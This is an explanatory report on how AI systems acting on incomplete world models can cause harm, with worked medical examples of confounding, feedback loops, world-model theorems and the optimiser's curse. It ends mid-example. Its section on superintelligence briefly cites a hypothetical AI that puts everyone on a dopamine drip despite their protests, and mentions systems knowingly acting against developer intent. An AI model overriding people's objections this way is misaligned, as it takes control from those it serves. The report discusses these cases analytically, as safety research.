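# Risks from capable AI acting on incomplete models of the world

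## What it means to act on an incomplete model

An AI system that recommends a drug or steers a vehicle relies on a model of how its surroundings work and what its actions will do. That model comes mostly from data, which are incomplete. When the missing information matters for a decision, the system can confidently make a harmful choice even though its reasoning is sound and nobody is trying to misuse it. Statisticians have studied versions of this problem for decades, including confounding and missing data. It has become a concern in AI safety as people let AI systems act with less supervision. Most of the examples come from medicine, because health records show what staff measured and treated but omit much else about the patient.

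### World models and their gaps

A world model is whatever in a system determines its predictions about the state of the world and how the world responds to actions. It may be an explicit component, such as a simulator that a robot queries before moving, or implicit in the weights of a network that wasn't built to simulate anything. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a narrower definition for systems that plan. Such a system compresses its history of observations and actions into an internal state, then uses that state and a candidate action to produce a probability distribution over what comes next. This definition mostly excludes one-shot predictors such as medical risk scores. The broader definition suits medicine better, because a doctor who acts on a score relies on the model of patients and treatments behind it.

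Every model omits nearly everything, so this report calls a model incomplete only if it lacks a variable, mechanism or possibility that matters for the decision at hand. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans well with a model that predicts rewards, values and moves but doesn't reconstruct the program's observations. But Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that the system needs to choose between safe actions. They imagine a robot whose internal state no longer includes the position of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner picks it, and the robot has too little time to stop.

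Misspecification is a separate defect in which no member of the model family matches the true process, so no amount of data can make the model right. If the true relationship is a curve and the family contains only straight lines, more data will only help find the best straight line.

### Chance, recognised uncertainty and missing factors

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 30% risk of dying. The outcome is uncertain partly because of chance, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Two patients alike in every respect can fare differently, and more data will not change that. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more or better data could reduce. A system can represent some of its epistemic uncertainty. For example, if its training data included twelve patients with a rare disease, it can report a wide range of possible risks for the thirteenth, or pass the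 case to a person.

A factor that the model does not contain gets no such range, and the usual arithmetic shows why. A common method trains several networks from different random starting points and splits the variance of their combined prediction ŷ for an input x in two:

Var(ŷ | x) = E_θ[ Var(ŷ | x, θ) ] + Var_θ( E[ŷ | x, θ] )

Here θ is one network's set of parameters. The first term, the average noise that the networks predict, is the estimate of chance. The second, the disagreement among the networks, is the estimate of missing knowledge. Neither term compares the predictions with the truth. If all the networks share an omission, they will agree, and the second term will be small.

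Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, make this argument and illustrate it on artificial data. In one region of their data, the true curve was hard to learn and the noise was close to zero. The ensemble of networks missed the curve there, but its members barely disagreed, and its noise estimate rose to account for the error. The networks could in principle have represented the curve, but regularisation, the part of training that penalises complicated fits, prevented them from learning it. The problem is more basic when the true process lies outside the model family, because no model in the family can represent it. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on wind-power forecasting, adds a term to the formula for this bias but acknowledges that the term is difficult to quantify in practice.

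A system's own figures reflect both chance and the uncertainty it has recognised, but they don't identify a factor missing from its model. At most, the missing factor appears as extra noise. This suggests the wrong remedy, because someone who attributes the errors to chance has no reason to look for a new variable.

### False beliefs, wrong goals and misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts the risks of advanced AI partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do damage. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will cause harm. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and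 causes a blackout. Even an agent with perfect aims would have made this mistake, though a maintenance record might have prevented it.

The border is less sharp than the example suggests. Shah and colleagues use "knowing" so broadly that a system counts as misaligned even if training has led it to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good. A false belief about what is good therefore counts as misalignment, while a false belief about a transmission line does not.

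The paper leaves mistakes out of its scope, on the ground that testing and other ordinary safety engineering should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. It also sets a very high bar for severity, harm to humanity at large, which wrongly withholding a drug from thousands of patients would not meet. The argument about testing is persuasive for faults that a test can expose, but weaker for incomplete models, because a test drawn from the same records as the training data is missing the same information.

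### How health records are partial

Partial data cover only some variables, people or situations, and the process that produced the data often determined which ones. Hospitals and insurers, for example, keep records to deliver care and get paid for it. *Methodological challenges in studying disease processes using observational cohort data* warns that such records may omit important risk factors, including those that influence the choice of treatment. Even the recorded variables have many missing values. In *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records*, Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues (2025) write that key clinical variables are often missing 15–30% of their values, and mention Belgian hospitals that recorded height and weight inconsistently.

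Why data are missing matters more than how much is missing. If a laboratory drops a tube, the gap has nothing to do with the patient. If staff weigh older patients more often, the gap depends on age, which is in the record, so an analyst can correct for it. But the record alone is not enough to correct for a value that is missing because of what it is, as when a heavy drinker leaves the question about alcohol blank. In symbols, P(M | X, Y) ≠ P(M | X), where M means "missing", X is the recorded data and Y is the unrecorded value.

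Doctors order medical tests when they suspect a problem, so the results tend to over-represent harder cases. *Demographics, medication use, and admission characteristics of patients hospitalized with diabetes* found that, across eight Ontario hospitals, 12.9% of all patients and 21.3% of those with a diabetes code had a measurement of HbA1c, the standard marker of long-term blood sugar. Sicker patients also have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Those with life-threatening illness had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, so a researcher who keeps only the well-documented patients ends up with a sicker sample.

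Many datasets also use billing codes in place of diagnoses. *Validation of Recorded Diagnoses of Acute Kidney Injury Among Surgical Patients* checked the codes in a Japanese hospital database and found that they caught 4.1% of the true cases, probably in part because Japanese hospitals earn nothing extra for coding this complication. That figure is extreme; in the Ontario study, a diabetes code in any position on the record caught 95.9% of the cases identified by manual chart review. A systematic review, *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, rates the ability of codes to find true cases as moderate to high, with wide variation. A model trained on codes has no column marking which ones are reliable. Modest error rates can matter too. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared a pneumonia dataset with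 a gold standard and found that errors in a minority of cases substantially shifted the mortality figure.

Some people are hardly in the data. An insurer's database covers only the people it insures. *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* (Weber, Adams and colleagues, 2017) observes that a single hospital's record can miss critical events when the patient is treated elsewhere. Gurupur and colleagues cite evidence that when people delay care because of cost, conditions they report having are often missing from their records.

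The last kind of gap is the easiest to overlook, because the column is full. Outcomes in a health record are outcomes after treatment. QRISK3, a score that British general practitioners use when deciding on statins, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Its developers ignored the fact that some patients started statins during those years. van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, describe such a figure as a risk "under current care": a person may score low because similar people got the drug in time. (The best-known case is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals had treated them intensively.)

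### A worked example of confounding

In a hypothetical example, 2,000 patients have the same disease, half with severe cases and half with mild ones, and doctors give a drug mostly to the patients with severe cases.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 900 | 270 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
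| All | 1,000 | 275 (27.5%) | 1,000 | 130 (13%) |

The drug lowers deaths in both groups, but in the bottom row it appears to double them because of confounding. Confounding occurs when a common cause of an action and an outcome makes their association differ from the action's effect. Here the common cause is severity, since doctors are more likely to prescribe the drug to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die.

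If severity is deleted from the records, a model trained on what remains learns the bottom row and estimates that treatment adds 14.5 percentage points to the risk of death, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 18. In fact, the drug lowers the risk by 7.5 points. If doctors treated everyone, half the patients would face a 30% risk and half a 5% risk, or 17.5% on average. If they treated no one, the average would be 25%. Training on a hundred times as many patients would narrow the interval to between 14.2 and 14.8 without correcting the error.

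This model is incomplete, but it isn't misspecified in any useful sense. It consists of two numbers, and it can represent the right pair for the decision, 17.5% and 25%. Fitting it to the records produces the wrong pair. A bigger network trained on the same columns would learn the same wrong pair.

The two pairs differ because predicting is different from intervening. The 27.5% is the death rate among patients whom doctors chose to treat, or P(death | treated). The 17.5% is the death rate we would see if all patients were given the drug, which statisticians write P(death | do(treat)). The two rates coincide in a randomised trial, because a coin toss decides who gets the drug and severity no longer does. Ordinary records don't ensure this, because severity can still influence whom doctors treat.

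Real models behave in the same way. Van Geloven and colleagues examined PREDICT, a cardiovascular model built on the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one hypothetical woman, a smoker, it gives a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood-pressure medication and 8% if she does not. The model leaves out earlier high blood pressure, which is presumably why people take the drugs, so nobody should read the figures as advice to stop taking them.

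Adding variables to a model does not always help. A model of covid-19 deaths built on the records of more than 17 million British adults estimated a lower risk for smokers than for non-smokers. It also adjusted for respiratory disease, which smoking causes, and this probably hid some of the harm from smoking. The researchers warned against reading the results as causal. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policy-makers did so anyway, and France nearly excluded smokers from its protective measures.

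### Calibrated for prediction, wrong for action

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The two-number model is perfectly calibrated, since 27.5% of the patients to whom it assigns a 27.5% risk die. A hospital could safely use it to forecast deaths under its existing prescribing habits.

Suppose the hospital instead follows the model's advice and withdraws the drug. Deaths among the 2,000 patients rise from 405 to 500, and the death rate among untreated patients is now 25%, compared with the 13% the model predicted. Following the model's advice has caused a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it is used in. A shift can also have causes other than the model. At a second hospital, the drug and the disease are the same and only the prescribing differs. Doctors there give the drug to 900 mild and 100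 severe patients, and 7.5% of treated patients die, compared with 37% of untreated patients.

In the first hospital, the deaths would reveal that the forecast had failed, but some measures of accuracy can improve even when using a model harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that has been giving radiotherapy to all its dying patients and decides to keep it only for those with the longest predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model gets better at ranking patients by survival. The paper also proves, for a simplified setting, that if a model is well calibrated both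 before and after deployment, using it has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for the decision.

Acting on the model can also prevent new evidence against it from appearing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the technology later improves enough to save some of these patients, nobody finds out, because none of them receive the treatment.

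Models can be worth having even if they are not causal. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue this in *Precision psychiatry*, on the ground that clinical prediction models are meant to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, not the effect of an intervention. That seems right, and van Geloven and colleagues also accept such models for planning care. The problem arises when someone uses the estimate to choose a treatment that changes the risk.

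### Why capability raises the stakes

A doctor who is shown a wrong risk score may have seen how ill the treated patients were and may ignore the score. A more capable system is given more steps to carry out, and each step it takes alone removes a chance for someone to notice a fact the system is missing. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe agentic systems that retrieve evidence, select tests and coordinate a sequence of steps, and argue that these systems increase the need for limited permissions and for handing cases to a human.

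The harm also depends on how many people the system's advice reaches. A physician with a false belief about a drug harms her own patients, and her colleagues may believe something else, but copies of one AI model all share the same omission. In the invented example, withdrawing the drug leads to 95 additional deaths per 2,000 patients, or 4,750 if the same advice governs the care of 100,000. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become more difficult as the gap between the system's abilities and the overseer's widens, especially when the system works at machine speed. A long run of good answers also gives people a reason to stop checking.

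Shah and colleagues, however, list better capabilities among the remedies for AI mistakes, and they must be right about many mistakes. A system that knew some medicine might suspect that doctors had given the drug to the sickest patients, and ask for the severity data before advising anyone. But it would need that data, because no system, however intelligent, could tell from the two percentages in the bottom row of the table whether the drug saves lives or kills.

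## Theory: how much of the world a capable agent must get right

Two percentages are very little information, and a highly capable system would usually have much more. There is also a serious argument that a system couldn't be so capable without an accurate model of the world. If that is right, the problem of incomplete models will go away as systems improve.

The idea that a capable agent must model its world dates back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved something weaker than the title, since a controller that does the same thing in every situation can count as a "model" in their sense. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world. Since 2024, several papers have proved more exact versions of Conant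 and Ashby's claim.

### Competence when the environment changes

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that sees some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for instance by fixing the value of a variable, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must make its decision in the changed environment without retraining. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best achievable one.

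"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent has zero regret under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its decisions almost always determine a full causal model of whatever influences the score, including variables the agent never observes. If the regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximate and may lack some weak causal links.

The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor treats anyone whose chance of having a disease is above 50%, and we want to know how common she thinks the disease is. We tell her that someone has infected a random fraction r of the patients, and we raise r until she starts treating everyone. If she switches at r = 37.5%, she must believe the original rate was 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these switching points determine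 the whole model.

Richens and Everitt's own medical example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to keep making good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. They conclude that a medical AI with the same ability must have learned a similarly accurate causal model. A model that has learned one hospital's prescribing habits, like the one in the drug example, lacks this ability.

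The result has two limits that matter for medicine. It covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, such as diagnoses, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further. They also note that some shifts, including new selection biases and changes in which variables exist, are not naturally described as interventions. So an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still make mistakes when a different kind of patient starts to appear in the records.

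### Competence across many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. They define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities.

A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The theorem states that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

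|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. This is true however the agent was built or trained, so even an agent without an explicit model must have this information in its policy, the rule that maps its situation and goal to an action.

The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We give the robot the goal of either pressing a green button and then having the door open at most k times in 25 pushes, or pressing a red button and then having it open more than k times. The robot has no control over how often the door opens, so its choice of button is a bet on whether the door will open more than k times.

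We repeat the question with increasing values of k. A perfect agent switches from red to green when "at most k" becomes more likely than not. If the door opens 30% of the time, it switches at k = 7, because the chance of at most six openings is 34% and the chance of at most seven is 51%. We then estimate the probability as 7/25 = 0.28. An agent with a failure rate of 10% may get close calls wrong. At k = 7 it could still press red, since a 49% chance of success is more than nine-tenths of 51%. It would then switch at k = 8, and we would estimate 0.32.

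The theorem's conditions are stricter than they need to be. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure for recovering an agent's world model, using a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

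Some planning ahead seems essential. A second theorem in the same paper shows that if an agent is only good at goals it must reach in the next step, nobody can recover any of the transition probabilities from its choices. A medical risk score doesn't plan at all, so however accurate it is, this argument gives no reason to think it contains a model of treatment effects.

### Why rare events can stay unknown

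For goals of depth 51 and a failure rate of 10%, the denominator in the bound is 50 × 0.9 = 45. (The door example has depth 51 because each of the 25 pushes takes two steps and the button takes one.) If an event follows an action half the time, the error is at most about 0.105, so the estimate lies between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. If it follows one time in a thousand, the error is at most about 0.0067.

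The second figure is almost seven times the probability of the event itself, so a model that rates the event as impossible is well within the bound. In the door example, a one-in-a-thousand event has only a 2.5% chance of happening even once in 25 pushes, so a robot that considers it impossible will place the same bets as one that knows the true probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not have to learn some low-probability transitions. At the same failure rate, the bound excludes an estimate of zero only when the goals are more than 2,200 steps deep.

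If the event is a fatal drug reaction, an agent that treats 100,000 patients will cause about a hundred deaths that were impossible according to its model.

An agent that was competent at *every* goal of depth 51 would have to know more than this, because some of those goals can be reached only through the rare event, and an agent that believed the event impossible wouldn't know how to pursue them. But the proof doesn't use these goals. What an agent has to know also depends on what people ask it to do, and few training tasks are likely to require a system to bring about a fatal drug reaction.

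### What the assumptions exclude

The 2025 theorem assumes that the probabilities of moving between states never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Medicine violates both assumptions, because treatments and diseases change over the years and death is irreversible. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, whereas the danger in an incomplete model comes from what the system cannot observe. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

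*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the green and red buttons achieves at least half the best success rate, and we can't learn anything about the door from its choices. The bound is also looser. With the same depth and failure rate as before, the largest possible error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19 for the even-odds event, and from 0.0067 to about 0.07 for the one-in-a-thousand event.

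Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent sees only part of its environment, even if every state looks the same to it. Whether this is useful in medicine depends on how the goals are phrased. The theorem's goals refer to the true states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The theorem assumes that the agent is good at these goals, and therefore that it has somehow learned about things it can't see. Cifuentes points out that if the goals are phrased in terms of observations, an optimal agent may not need to know the true probabilities. A system that learns only from health records has goals of this second kind, because its training can reward it only for getting the recorded columns right.

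*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, March 2026) takes a different approach to hidden states. Its "selection theorems" show what an agent must keep track of to do well on a given set of bets about what it will observe after a series of actions. If two histories call for opposite bets and the odds are clear, an agent that treats them as the same will lose on at least one of them. An agent with a low rate of loss must therefore remember the difference. The theorems assume only that the agent does well on average, which is more realistic than assuming competence at every goal.

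The conclusions are also weaker, because perfect betting at even odds shows only whether an event is more or less likely than not. To recover the probability, one has to offer the agent a choice between the same bet and lotteries with many different odds. The theorems also need a varied set of tests, because if one answer is nearly always right, an agent can do well by always giving it, without having learned anything. This is usually the case with rare harms, where a system can do very well by always predicting that no harm will occur.

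A low average error can also hide a serious mistake. Richens and colleagues' test environment has 2,000 probabilities to learn (20 × 5 × 20). An average error of 0.001 would allow the agent to be completely wrong about what one action does in one state if it were right about everything else. If the action is rarely needed, ordinary use might not reveal the error for a long time.

Nayebi remarks that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. Even an agent that knows the exact probability of every outcome of every action cannot answer some questions. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. Those probabilities are the same whether the drug does nothing or cures half the patients and harms the other half.

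### From competence back to the data

All these theorems assume that an agent is already competent and conclude that it has an accurate model. They do not show that training on partial data will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but if the model can't be identified from the training data, the agent can't learn it and so can't generalise.

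Suppose a drug saves 8 patients in 100 in one possible world and kills 8 in 100 in another, but the two worlds produce identical records because doctors' unrecorded reasons for prescribing it differ. A system that has only the records must give the drug with the same probability, q, in both. Compared with the best policy for each world, it loses 8(1 − q) lives per 100 patients in the first and 8q in the second. Whatever q is, at least one of these losses is 4 or more. A more intelligent system could do better only by using information from outside the records, such as knowledge of how the drug acts on the body.

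The theorems imply that a system must have an accurate model of its environment to reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals, so a system that cannot learn such a model from the available data will not reliably achieve them. Richens and colleagues draw this second conclusion when discussing the limits of strong AI. They list confounding and limited data among the obstacles to learning accurate models, and argue that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as overcoming these obstacles.

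This is not reassuring, because tests can miss incompetence. If the tests have the same gaps as the training data, a system can pass all of them without meeting the conditions of any theorem.

An agent that is competent in one environment may not be competent in another. Richens and colleagues consider two variables that change at the same moment, such as two laboratory values that rise together. An agent could be optimal for every goal in its own environment without knowing which variable causes the other, but it would need to know once someone introduced a treatment that acts on only one of them. By this argument, adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

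An agent can also plan very well with a false model. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is nearly optimal according to its own model, whether or not that model is true. The same questioning procedure then recovers the agent's model, including its errors. Coherent long-range planning is therefore evidence that a system has some model, but only success in the world is evidence that the model is right.

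### Would a superintelligent system still get facts wrong?

People who worry about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, disagree about how much factual error matters. On one view, such a system would know the relevant facts, and the danger lies in its goals. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, attributes a view of this kind to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the subject. In the post's scenario, a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make humans happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip despite their protests. The AI isn't certain that it is right, and it updates its beliefs when people object, but it goes ahead anyway, presumably because their objections don't change its goal.

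A capable system has a reason to correct its false beliefs, because they get in the way of almost anything it might be trying to do. It has no comparable reason to correct its goals, so its beliefs are likely to improve more reliably than its goals. The theorems support the claim about beliefs, at least for facts that affect the system's success often enough.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) says we cannot accept "confidently wrong predictions" from a future superintelligent AI about the harm its actions could cause. One argument for expecting such errors is that competence takes practice as well as knowledge. People learn surgery partly by making mistakes under supervision, but a superintelligent system would soon be acting in situations where nobody, including the system, had any practice.

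Knowledge can reduce the amount of practice an agent needs. An engineer who understands aerodynamics, for example, crashes fewer prototypes. A very capable system might also build detailed simulations and rehearse in them before acting. This is plausible where known laws govern the outcome, since the system can calculate what it has never seen. It works less well for particular facts, such as how ill a patient was on the day a doctor chose a drug, because a simulation built from records that omit this fact will omit it too.

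Another reply is that occasional errors would not make a superintelligent system any less dangerous, since people make mistakes all the time and still dominate chimpanzees. That seems right about whether humans could win a conflict with such a system, but it leaves open whether a system with good intentions might do a great deal of harm by accident.

The two views are compatible, because a system could have a bad goal and a false belief at once, but they suggest different precautions. If factual errors are never the problem, a system with the right goals needs little outside checking. But if they sometimes are, even that system needs a way to find out what it is missing before it acts on a large scale.

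The best hope is that a capable system would investigate what its model lacks, by asking for the missing variable or running a trial. Its skill at choosing what to investigate would matter a lot. Richens and colleagues agree that an agent will have to learn some things on the job wherever it cannot learn an adequate model in advance, but they note that the speed of interaction with the world limits how fast it can learn. If a drug takes five years to show its effect, the trial will take five years however intelligent the system that designed it, and some of the patients will get the worse treatment.

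## Theory: how planning and learning enlarge a model's errors

A system that plans and learns often corrects its model, but planning and learning can also make the model's errors worse, even when the system reasons well. A planner tends to pick the options that its model overrates. A learner can become certain of something false, or act in ways that hide the evidence against it. False certainty can then lead an agent to stop deferring to people who know better.

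### Choosing the best-looking option

Suppose a system compares ten worthless drugs, each with a true value of 0. Its estimates are unbiased but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The system picks the drug with the highest estimate, which it has probably overrated. On average, the chosen drug's estimated value is about 1.5. With 100 drugs the average is about 2.5, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

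This is the optimiser's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed for decisions in general. It weakens when the options really differ, because a better option needs less luck to come out on top. A wiki entry, *Optimizer's curse*, quotes their simplest case, in which the best of three worthless options looks worth 0.85. If the true values are instead one standard deviation apart, the best option wins 73% of the time, and the winner disappoints by 0.54 on average. (The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* the paper (2007) traces that figure to an error in their simulation.)

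Disappointment doesn't always mean a bad choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the system has no other reason to prefer one option, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The choice suffers when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a hospital's system compares an established drug, known to be worth 1, with untested drugs that are actually worth 0. The chance that it overrates at least one untested drug enough to prefer it to the established one is 16% with one untested drug, 82% with ten, and close to 100% with 100.

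The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one would expect of an option of that kind:

shrunken estimate = m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here x is the raw estimate and σ is the standard deviation of its error. The prior is what the system assumes before it sees any estimates, namely that the true values have mean m and standard deviation τ. If the prior is right, the shrunken estimates are right on average, even for the drug with the highest estimate. But if the system assumes that the untested drugs' effects have a standard deviation of 1 when all of those drugs are worthless, it will shrink the highest of 100 estimates from 2.5 to 1.25 and still abandon the established drug.

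A better approach, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, is to learn the spread of true values from the estimates themselves. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that Smith and Winkler used it, as did another paper published a year later. If errors alone could explain how much 100 estimates vary, the true values are probably close together, so the analysis shrinks the estimates almost to their mean.

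This works only if the system has an accurate estimate of how large its errors are, and an incomplete model can make that estimate badly wrong. Suppose the system estimates each drug's value from so many records that the random error has a standard deviation of only 0.1, but confounding adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. The analysis will treat nearly all the variation as real differences between the drugs and shrink the estimates by only about 1%.

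### Planning inside a learned simulator

A planner that uses a learned simulator chooses among far more options. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million plans. If all of them were worthless and the errors in their predicted values were independent, the highest predicted value would be more than five standard deviations above zero. The real figure is lower because plans that share steps also share errors.

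A simulator's errors are also likely to be largest where it had the least data. Doctors avoid very high doses, for example, so hospital records contain little data on them. A simulator trained on those records might learn that patients recover faster at the higher end of ordinary doses, extend that trend, and predict that an enormous dose would work best. No doctor would ask about such a dose, but a planner that searches for the highest predicted value will find it. As Wang and colleagues note, the planner's search determines which parts of the simulator matter most. The simulator's average accuracy on past patients may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the plan the planner chooses.

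Some systems use a simulator only during training, to learn a policy from imagined experience. Wang and colleagues point out that the policy can keep the simulator's biases after the system no longer uses it. Testing the policy in the same simulator is unlikely to reveal these biases.

Errors can also build up over time. To look ten days ahead, a simulator typically predicts the patient's condition tomorrow and uses that prediction as the starting point for the following day. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 unit, and any existing error is multiplied by L from one day to the next. After H days the total error is

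1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1) = (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

If the body tends to return to normal, so that L is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10. If small differences grow, as they might in a spreading infection, and L is 1.1, the total is about 16 after ten days and more than 1,100 after fifty. Long plans are therefore much riskier when the process amplifies small differences.

The best way to stop these errors from accumulating is to plan again after each new measurement, starting from the patient's real condition. This fails if the first action is irreversible or nobody measures the variable that matters. It also doesn't remove the bias towards overrated plans. Pessimism, which means using a low estimate of an action's value where the model is uncertain, can make the enormous dose less attractive, but only if the system detects that its model is uncertain about such doses.

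### Becoming certain of a false model

More data would help with random errors, but in a misspecified model it can push the probability of a false hypothesis toward 1. This can happen because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another. It raises the probability of those that predicted the data best, even if all of them are wrong.

Suppose a learner is judging a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. It starts out giving them equal probability. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4, and each tail divides them by the same amount, so

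log-odds for 60% = (heads − tails) × ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405 × (heads − tails)

After 10,000 tosses with 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, the log-odds are about 40, or odds of roughly 400 quadrillion to one. Yet both hypotheses are equally wrong, and a fair coin produces an imbalance at least this large about a third of the time. After 10,000 tosses, the learner has a 94% chance of being more than 95% sure of one hypothesis or the other.

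The learner's beliefs also never settle. In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) analyse the same problem with hypotheses of 25% and 75%. The log-odds follow a random walk with no drift, so the learner keeps swinging between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

The general result dates from Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner with enough data ends up considering only the hypotheses that fit best, whether or not any of them is true. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

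KL(Q‖Q_θ) = E_Q[ log( q(Y) / q_θ(Y) ) ]

where q(Y) is the true probability of an observation Y and q_θ(Y) is the probability that hypothesis θ gives it. A smaller value means a better fit. Esponda and Pouzo show that hypotheses with a worse fit lose probability exponentially fast. If a single hypothesis fits best, the learner settles on it permanently. For a fair coin and the hypotheses 25%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the winner is 60%.

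A larger model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters. Learners that don't use Bayes' rule can have the same problem. Maximum likelihood chooses the hypothesis under which the data are most probable, and a 1982 result by the economist Halbert White, cited by Esponda and Pouzo, shows that this method also ends up at the best fit. Much neural network training is based on maximum likelihood, although White's result doesn't describe everything that happens in practice.

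An agent could catch this error by comparing the winning hypothesis with the data as well as with its rivals. If the coin really landed heads 60% of the time, 10,000 tosses would give about 6,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 49. The actual count is 19 standard deviations lower, so anyone who checked would reject both hypotheses. The theory leaves out this check because Esponda and Pouzo assume an agent that never considers whether its whole model might be wrong. They mention newer work on agents that do.

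This reply works when the misfit is visible in the data. But the two-number drug model in the first section would pass any such check, because it matches its records exactly.

### Actions that confirm the error

The learner in the coin example has no influence on how the coin lands, but a system that chooses treatments affects what data it sees next and may produce data that fit its false model.

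Esponda and Pouzo describe the possible end points as Berk–Nash equilibria. In the simplest kind, the agent repeats an action that is best according to its beliefs, and those beliefs are the best available fit to the data the action produces. They prove that if an agent's behavior settles down, it settles at one of these equilibria. One of their examples is a worker who overrates his ability. When his output is lower than he expected, he concludes that effort achieves little, so he works less than he should.

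A dosing system could make a similar mistake. Suppose patients actually improve by 4 points without a drug and by 10 more points for every milligram they take. Side effects subtract half the square of the dose, in points, so the best dose is 10 mg, which gives a net improvement of 104 − 50 = 54 points. The system's model has the correct form and the correct side effects, but it wrongly fixes the improvement without the drug at 20 points, perhaps because its records omit the sickest untreated patients, and it has to estimate the effect per milligram from the results.

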